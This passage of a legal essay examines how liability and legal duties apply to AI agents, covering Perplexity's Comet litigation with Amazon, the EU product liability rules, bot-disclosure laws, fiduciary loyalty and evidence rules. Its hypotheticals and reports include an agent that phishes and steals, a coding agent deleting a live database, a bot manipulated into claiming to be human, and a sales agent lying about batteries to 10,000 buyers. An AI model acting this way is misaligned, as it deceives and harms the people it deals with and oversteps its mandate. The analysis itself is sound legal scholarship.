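A design claim can cover choices that no single employee made, such as letting children use the product. But it requires proof about the design, which may be harder than showing that one message was careless. The company and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will weigh that proof in this case.

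Companies describe their software in whatever way suits their case. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, while Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a neutral tool that responded to users. Both arguments failed, but another company won with the "tool" argument in August 2026.

### Whose permission a shopping agent needs

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. If a user asks for running shoes, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

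According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release of its Comet browser that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to make the Assistant identify itself. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. An appeals court soon paused her order.

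If a shopper sent a human assistant instead, Amazon would probably have a good case. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept logging in to Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this broke the hacking law because the owners' permission was not enough once the site had refused.

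The same court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the user was the person who accessed the site. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

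The court therefore never decided whether an AI agent shares its user's permission, since the Assistant doesn't need permission if it doesn't enter the site. This gives shoppers more freedom with software than with a human helper, whom Amazon could ban by name. But the judges had a good reason, as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI agent.

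The result depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Many AI agents contact websites from their developer's computers, and Ropes & Gray warns that a court might treat those developers as the ones entering the site. Two agents could then do the same shopping for the same person, but only one of the developers would need Amazon's permission. The judges also limited the decision to this statute and these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

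The ruling may have moved the risk to users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue them. The court noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. Suing customers would be bad for business, but a shop could close their accounts instead.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon argued that an app that buys things for people should respect a shop's refusal, as food delivery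 apps do with restaurants. So far, technical blocking and a contract have helped Amazon more than the hacking law has.

### What an employee can do that an AI agent cannot

The comparison with an employee is imperfect because an employee can be sued as well as the employer. Both the bakery and its driver are liable for the accident, so the injured person can sue the driver if the bakery has gone bankrupt, and the risk of being sued gives the driver a reason to drive carefully. When an AI agent causes harm, only the principal can pay.

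An employee can also refuse an illegal order, and the law sometimes protects those who do. In 1959 a California court let Peter Petermann, a union employee, sue over his dismissal. He said the union fired him for telling a legislative committee the truth after his superiors instructed him to lie. A developer can train an AI agent to refuse illegal orders, but the law doesn't generally require developers to do so. The agent has no legal claim if its user switches to a more obedient one.

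Petermann's case also shows why it helps that employees can testify. A court can put an employee under oath and punish him for lying, and what he says may expose his employer. An AI agent leaves records, and investigators can run it again, but the company being sued usually controls both the records and the agent.

Employees also have lives outside their jobs, so courts don't hold employers responsible for everything their employees do. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* would apply the same idea to AI. Users would be responsible for what their agents did unless an agent went wildly beyond the scope of its "employment," which a court would determine from the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's prompts. If someone asked an agent to book a flight and it kidnapped an airline boss's son to get the tickets, the user presumably wouldn't be responsible.

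It is hard to decide what counts as "wildly." The phishing agent stole, but it did so to make the business profitable, which is what the entrepreneur had asked for. Gervais and Nay suggest that a broad instruction could bring everything an agent does to carry it out within the scope. That is closer to how courts treat human employees, who can be acting within the scope of their job when they commit fraud for their employer. This approach would make the entrepreneur liable even though he didn't know what the agent was doing.

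An AI agent may also have several principals, since the user, the provider and the developer all shape what it does. Courts have faced a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a company loading a ship, and the driver injured a man by handling the crane carelessly. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. The contract made the hirer responsible, but the judges did not treat that as decisive.

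By that reasoning, the developer of an AI agent would often be liable, because the user decides what the agent should do while the developer's training largely determines how. User agreements that put all responsibility on the user would not settle who is liable. The argument is weaker where the user gave detailed instructions about the method, or where the developer released the model openly and has no control over how people run it. If nobody can trace the agent to anyone, the rule about lent workers does not help.

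### The same care as with a person

Ayres and Balkin's rule, that nobody should owe less care by using an AI agent in place of a person, is a good starting point because it removes the temptation to buy software just to escape liability. But what a principal owes under the rule depends on what kind of worker the agent replaces. If the agent does an employee's work, the principal should be liable for its careless mistakes, as an employer would be. If it does an independent contractor's work, the principal generally would not have been liable for the contractor's careless mistakes. The phishing entrepreneur might otherwise have hired staff or a marketing agency, and a court would have to guess which.

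To see what difference the rule makes, suppose a company that manages several thousand flats has an AI agent take over from the staff who read repair requests and decide which are urgent. A tenant writes that the boiler keeps going out and the whole family has headaches, which are signs of carbon monoxide poisoning. The agent files the message as a routine heating problem, and the tenant ends up in hospital.

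Suppose such mistakes by the agent cause $200,000 of injuries a year, and a competent person would have avoided $150,000 of them. Tenants' claims would depend on the liability rule:

| Rule | What the tenant must show | What the company pays a year |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company chose, tested or supervised the agent carelessly | Nothing, if it was careful |
| Vicarious liability, as if for an employee | A competent employee would have treated the message as urgent | $150,000 |
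| Strict liability | The agent's mistake caused the injury | $200,000 |

Now suppose the human staff had caused $100,000 of injuries a year, half of them through carelessness, and the company had to pay for that half. Replacing the staff with the agent saves $80,000 in wages but adds $100,000 of injuries, so it is a bad idea overall.

Under negligence, the company would gain $130,000 a year by switching to the software, because it would save $80,000 in wages and stop paying $50,000 for staff mistakes. A court might decide that the switch itself was negligent, but tenants would need the company's injury records to prove it. Under vicarious liability, the company would pay $100,000 more for injuries and save only $80,000, so it would keep its staff. This is a strong argument for reading Ayres and Balkin's rule to include vicarious liability. If the rule only required the company to choose and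 supervise the software carefully, the company would still owe less than it did before the switch.

Strict liability would also keep the company from switching. But if it applied only to machines, it could discourage the company from using a better agent that was no more dangerous than its staff, just as it could discourage driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. Rhode Island's failed bill tried to avoid this by making developers strictly liable only when the same conduct by a human would have been a tort or crime.

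### Product liability in Europe

The European Union is about to make it easier to sue the developer. Its revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member countries have until that day to write it into national law. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. The main changes for AI are these:

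- Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially does not.
- A developer can be liable for defects that appear later, if they come from updates it controls or from its failure to provide a needed security update.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim has a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.
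- A court can presume a defect or its link to the injury if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

The poisoned tenant could sue the agent's developer under these rules without having bought anything from it. The tenant would need to show only that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, not that a human would have done better. The property company only used the product, so it would normally not be liable under the directive, and any claim against it would depend on national law.

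The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The family in the Florida case could have used such a law, but Moffatt and the phishing victims could not. The company whose live database a coding agent deleted couldn't have used it either, because the data were for business use. A model that went on sale before the deadline stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially changes it.

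### Whether liability for humans is enough

Gervais and Nay would keep all responsibility with humans and companies. A court would use five factors, including how independently the system acted and how persistently it pursued its goal, to decide whether to treat its actions as intentional. The court would then divide responsibility among the developer that trained the system, the business that deployed it, whoever built it into a larger system, and the user. A company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its AI went too far, because greater autonomy would count against the company. If the company could not explain what its system did, a court could draw conclusions against it.

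The factors are more useful for ruling out excuses than for dividing liability. They describe the system, so they would give the same result whether the developer or the property company was careless.

Arbel and colleagues object that humans often can't prevent the harm, and they illustrate this with their story about the murderous Walmart employee. They agree that Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the killings or the company could easily have stopped them. But they think AI agents will often be like an employee nobody could have stopped, because training doesn't reliably produce the goals a developer intends. They compare training to teaching a puppy not to urinate in the living room, only to find that it thinks the bedroom is allowed.

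If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the victims could sue only Walmart, they would often get nothing, because a killing spree would normally fall outside the scope of employment. Victims of an AI agent may be in the same position when it does something its principal neither wanted nor could have expected.

But Walmart can't change its employees' characters, while an AI developer can retrain its model and test the new version on thousands of cases before releasing it. Making developers pay for harm they could not have prevented at the time gives them a reason to look for ways to prevent it next time. Human liability can therefore do more to prevent harm by AI agents than harm by employees, if the developer is liable as well as the user.

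Holding the principal responsible achieves least when the principal is dead, abroad, untraceable or broke, as Arbel and colleagues point out. Penalising the agent may not help either, since if nobody can trace its owner, they probably can't trace its money. Motor accidents raise the same problem. Britain makes drivers buy insurance, and victims of uninsured or untraced drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the phishing victims even if nobody found the entrepreneur, though it would not make the next agent behave better.

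## Which duties can be imposed, kind by kind

Anyone who wants AI agents to obey the law has to decide which laws they should obey. The announcements for the Institute for Law & AI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI*, held in August 2025, and its *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* both listed this among the questions researchers had to resolve. The proceedings of the first workshop, by O'Keefe and colleagues, contain no list of laws, but they suggest that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly.

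Most legal duties fall into a few kinds, and duties of the same kind tend to work or fail on AI systems for the same reasons. The first table shows whether seven kinds of duty work, given four facts about AI systems: they run as many copies, act at great scale, may intend nothing and may have nothing to lose.

| Kind of duty | Copies | Scale | No intent | Nothing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward conduct (no trespass, no false statements) | Works: the act is the same whichever copy did it | Penalties per act can become enormous | Works if the rule has no mental element | Someone with money must pay |
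| Disclosure and record-keeping | Works: one design change reaches every copy | Works: repeating a disclosure costs almost nothing | Works | Mostly works, because breaches are easy to see |
| Care | Works if courts look at all the copies together | One mistake can injure thousands | Works | Someone with money must pay |
| Intent | Difficult: each copy has its own instructions and memory | Difficult: 10,000 lies may come from one error | Fails without a substitute | Fails where the penalty is prison |
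| Loyalty and confidence | Difficult: one model may advise both sides | Small hidden commissions add up | Works: disloyalty need not be dishonest | Works if a company must give up its gains |
| Licence or status | Fails: every copy would share one exam result | Fails: one suspension would cut off every client | Rarely matters | Only a company would miss the licence |
| A human life (oaths, jury service, prison) | Fails: twelve copies are not twelve jurors | Fails: one model could sit on every jury | Fails: an oath appeals to conscience | Fails |

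The second table assigns the duties. A deployer is the business that puts an AI system to work, and a user is the person who gives it a task.

| Kind of duty | Can the AI system carry it? | Who should answer for a breach? | What wording must change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward conduct | Yes | The deployer, or a user who asked for the act | "A person who does X" must include a person whose AI system does X |
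| Disclosure and record-keeping | Yes | The developer, and anyone who turns the disclosure off | Remove "with intent to mislead" |
| Care | Partly | The deployer and the developer | Compare the conduct of all the copies, not one driver or clerk |
| Intent | Only where a court can test what it was aiming at | A human who shared the intent; for compensation, the deployer | Name a substitute, such as what a reasonable person would have expected |
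| Loyalty and confidence | No | Whoever writes the hidden instructions or takes the commission | Count instructions and payments from others as conflicts of interest |
| Licence or status | No | The licensed human or business | Ban false claims to hold the licence |
| A human life | No | A human | Replace "person" with "natural person" |

"Yes" means the system can do what the duty requires, so a legislature could make it a legal actor for that purpose. A human or company would still have to pay if the system disobeyed.

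The second table assigns a duty to the developer where only the system's design can ensure that it obeys, and to the deployer where obedience depends on the job the system is doing. The law of war draws a similar line. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, it mostly governs how states use weapons, and the International Court of Justice judged even nuclear weapons mainly by the context of their use. But the law of war bans biological weapons outright, because nobody can use them in a way that spares civilians. The proceedings suggest that rules about an AI system's design fit best where rules about its use can't ensure that it obeys.

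### Who has to disclose that a chatbot is a machine

California passed its first bot-disclosure law in 2018. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids a person to use a bot online to sell something or influence a vote if the person intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. A shop that never considers whether its chatbot sounds human doesn't break this rule.

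Assembly Member Lori Wilson's AB 410 would have required bots to be disclosed regardless of intent. An early version placed the duty on the bot itself, which had to disclose that it was a bot, answer truthfully when asked, and not try to mislead anyone about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes amendments that moved the duty to the person using the bot and added a way to enforce it. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), required that person to "ensure that the bot" met the same three requirements and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

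The committee was right to make the two changes together, because someone has to pay the penalty. The word "ensure" also requires more than giving the bot proper instructions. The committee's analysis describes a customer-service bot from Bland AI that was instructed to disclose that it was an AI but was easy to manipulate into claiming to be human. Under the amended bill, the business using that bot would have been liable for its false claim.

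Maine dropped the intent requirement in a different way. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit a person from using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead "a reasonable consumer" into believing it is human, unless there is a clear notice. California already has a similar test for companion chatbots, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

The European Union puts the main duty on the company that offers the system. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, extend this to AI agents that make bookings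 or negotiate contracts. Under the guidelines, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second disclosure partly serves the purpose of a register, since it gives an injured person a name. If the provider can't predict whom the agent will meet, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person.

Article 50 places other duties on the deployer. In the guidelines' example, a family uses an AI tool to make a deepfake for its Christmas card. The tool's provider must put a machine-readable mark in the image, but the family doesn't have to label it because the law exempts purely personal use. Someone who regularly makes money from such images would not be exempt.

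A disclosure duty on providers works less well for models that anyone can download, since a user can remove the disclosure. The guidelines cover open-source systems, and a company that modifies a system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. But a fraudster who modifies a copy for private use does not become a provider, because he doesn't offer it to anyone. A rule like California's or Maine's, which applies to whoever uses the bot, is therefore still necessary.

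### Whether an AI adviser can be loyal

An agent in the legal sense must put the principal's interests first. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a description of this duty of loyalty as a shift from "self-serving to other-serving." The duty usually includes keeping the principal's confidences.

A breach of the duty of loyalty can be established without proving a guilty mind. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market in trust for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand it over without finding any fraud.

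Suppose a shopping agent buys its user a bicycle for $420 when another shop sells the same one for $400, because the more expensive shop pays the agent's operator $30 for each sale. The user has lost $20. If a human agent had taken the secret commission, a court could also make him give up the $30, even if he thought the more expensive shop was better. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses a similar agent with hidden instructions to prefer certain sellers. It concludes that the agent would be working partly for the company that deployed it, and that agency law would treat the user's lost benefit as a harm.

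Participants at the 2025 workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the conditions that traditionally justify making someone a fiduciary, a person whom the law requires to act for another's benefit. There is less agreement about who should owe this duty. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the fiduciary should be the developer or the AI system. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as "digital fiduciaries." *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) instead places four duties on the developer: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of loyalty, a developer should not make design choices that put engagement or revenue ahead of users' welfare.

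The developer or deployer is the better choice, because the operator received the $30 and a court can't take it from the software. But a rule against companies' conflicts of interest won't cover every case. *Governing AI Agents* warns that AI agents can deceive and manipulate users even if they have no interests of their own. If an agent pushes a user towards a bad purchase for reasons nobody chose or profits from, the user's claim has to be for lack of care.

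*AI Agents and the Law* argues that a developer can interfere with an agent's duty of loyalty by imposing its own idea of harmlessness, and that the agent should be loyal except where an act would be illegal. That rule seems too strict. A human travel agent who objects to bullfighting can refuse to book tickets for it, as long as he doesn't pretend that they have sold out. A law for AI agents could likewise allow open refusals and forbid secret ones.

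Copies of a model make confidentiality harder to define. Many large American law firms must turn down a client if one of their lawyers already represents the other side, partly because lawyers in a firm share files and profits. If the same rule applied to copies of a model, a buyer couldn't use any model that the seller was already using, and there are only a few leading models. A better test would be whether the two agents share memory or instructions, rather than whether they share a model. Courts have relaxed the rules for human agents for similar reasons. In a 1992 case from Bermuda, the Privy Council held that an estate agent acting for two neighbours didn't have to tell one that the same buyer was also buying the other's house, because estate agents commonly act for competing sellers.

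O'Keefe and colleagues also report a proposal that AI systems should owe loyalty to the general public, or even to the Constitution, and balance these duties against the user's interests. This might stop an agent from helping its user harm strangers. But an agent with so many principals could justify almost any choice as loyal to one of them, and ordinary prohibitions would be clearer.

### Licences and the word "person"

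If one copy of a model passed a medical exam, every copy would have passed it. A regulator that suspended the model over one bad answer would leave all the model's patients without a doctor.

New York's failed bill would have applied licensing law to chatbots as if a human were in their place. Other states have written rules about the software's role. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) reports that Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 regulating the use of AI in licensed mental health services. In Tennessee, since July 2026, AI systems may not present themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Tennessee rule is easy to apply because it depends on what a chatbot claims to be, so nobody has to decide whether it is qualified.

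Other status rules use broad words that could cover AI systems by accident. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) analyses a bill that would prevent this in the state's open government laws by excluding AI systems and robots from terms such as "person" and "member of the public". A human could probably still use an agent to write a request for public records, so the bill would do little to limit the number of requests.

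### Evidence from something that cannot take an oath

American federal courts require a witness to swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, in a form designed "to impress that duty on the witness's conscience." A witness who lies can go to prison for perjury. A chatbot can produce the words of the oath, but doing so would give a court no extra reason to believe it.

Statements by AI systems can still reach a jury through human witnesses. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. He proposes treating what an AI system "told" a witness as if a person had said it (article summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). That would make it hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies.

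The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judges and lawyers who draft the federal evidence rules, preferred to compare AI output with expert evidence. Its proposed Rule 707 would have required AI output to meet the reliability standards for experts even when no expert presented it. In its May 2026 report, the committee said the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined."

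This objection to Bellin's proposal is weaker than it looks, since hearsay law also determines which statements a jury may hear without cross-examination. The exception for business records, for example, depends on the reliability of routine record-keeping, so a court could extend it to an AI system's logs. Other exceptions depend on human psychology. Courts admit what a startled person blurts out, on the theory that the person had no time to invent a lie, but a language model can generate one in under a second. Legislators would therefore have to go through the exceptions one by one.

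Neither approach will become law soon. After mixed public comments, the committee redrafted Rule 707 instead of recommending it. Under the new draft, a party relying on AI output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

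Jury service fails for a different reason. A jury needs twelve people who might disagree, and twelve copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. AI models may still be able to judge some questions much as jurors do. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study of negligence in which both human jurors and language models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness.

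### A false claim to 10,000 buyers

Suppose a California company resells used phones online and has an AI agent write the listings and answer questions. The agent works out that phones with new batteries sell faster, and falsely tells 10,000 buyers that their phones have them. Each buyer pays $200 for a phone worth $150, so together they lose $500,000. A salesman who sold 20 phones a day would need about two working years to tell 10,000 buyers the same lie, and customers would probably have complained long before then.

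The ban on false statements works best here. California's law against unfair business practices doesn't require intent, so the buyers can get their money back without proving what the agent knew. The penalty is more difficult, because the state can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia salesmen, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person deceived. Here that would allow a penalty of up to $25 million, 50 times the buyers' loss, for what may be one error. A judge could set a much lower figure, but a statute that based the penalty on the total harm or gain would be a better guide.

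Disclosure would have helped less. California's current bot law probably doesn't apply, because nobody meant to deceive buyers about whether they were talking to a machine. AB 410 could have added $10 million in penalties if the agent never identified itself. Under the European guidelines, buyers would have known they were dealing with an AI and which company it represented. They would probably still have believed what it said about the battery, but they would have known whom to sue.

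The company was also careless, because it knew which phones it had repaired and could have caught the false claim by checking a single listing against those records. The developer's position depends on whether the model tends to invent selling points. If it does, agents at other shops will be making similar claims, and the developer may be the only one who can see the pattern.

Fraud is much harder to prove, because nobody at the company knew about the lie. But if the 200th buyer complained and a manager read the message and left the agent running, the manager could be guilty of fraud in the remaining 9,800 sales, whatever the agent intended. Some legislators have removed the requirement to prove intent. O'Keefe and colleagues cite European Commission guidelines on banned AI practices, under which the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it.

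The agent owed no loyalty to the buyers, because it was selling for the company. If a buyer had used a shopping agent whose operator secretly took $5 from the reseller, the operator should have to give up the $5. California's requirement that second-hand dealers hold a licence needs no rewriting, because the company holds the licence, and revoking it would stop every copy of the agent from selling phones.

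At the trial, a human would have to testify about what happened. Bellin's proposal wouldn't keep the agent's messages out, because a statement is hearsay only when someone offers it to prove that it is true, and the buyers would use the messages to prove that they received a false claim. The agent's private notes would be harder to admit. If the agent had written "no battery replaced," the buyers would want the jury to believe the note. Hearsay law lets them use a statement by the other side's agent or employee, so a court would have to decide whether software counts as either.

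### Whether duties can be separated

A human's duties reinforce one another, but sorting them by kind treats each as something a legislature can move to a different bearer. A bookkeeper keeps honest records partly because a lawyer may question her about them under oath, and she tells the truth under oath because perjury can mean prison. Suppose the law gives the record-keeping to an AI agent and the duty to testify to a manager who has never read the records, and nobody can go to prison for what the agent wrote. The manager can then truthfully swear that he doesn't know what the records contain. The agent's reseller can blame the developer's model, and the developer can blame the reseller's instructions.

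O'Keefe and colleagues report that some workshop participants saw a similar danger, worrying that calling AI systems legal actors would deflect attention from developers. Others thought that duties would be unworkable without rights, since a fair trial of an AI agent might require a lawyer and an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this second criticism, but think an agent would still need far fewer rights than most legal persons. They conclude by asking what "exact bundle of duties and rights" AI agents should have.

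The law already imposes some duties on companies and not others, and has written extra rules to close the gaps. A company owes taxes and can commit crimes, but it can't serve on a jury or swear an oath. When someone sues a company in an American federal court and wants to question it before trial, the company must choose a human to answer for it. That person must testify about what the company knows or can reasonably find out, so they can't avoid a question by saying they never read the records. A legislature could apply the same rule to companies that run AI agents, and require them to keep the agents' logs so that the witness can consult them.

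A legislature can also prevent the reseller and the developer from blaming each other by making the deployer, here the reseller, responsible for any breach by its agent. The reseller could then recover the money from the developer if a fault in the model caused the breach, and the buyers would need to sue only the reseller. Duties can already overlap under European law, since the European Commission's guidelines say that a provider and a deployer can both have duties for the same AI system.

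This wouldn't help if the reseller had no money, so the reseller would need insurance as well. O'Keefe and colleagues are doubtful that insurance would also make deployers more careful, because insurers in cybersecurity, a similar field, don't seem to have improved their customers' security practices. A default rule also can't make someone guilty of a crime. A person who knowingly cheated 10,000 buyers out of $500,000 could go to prison. If the agent did it and nobody at the company knew, the buyers could each get their $50 back, but there would be nobody to imprison. Imprisoning the company's manager instead would be worse than imprisoning nobody.
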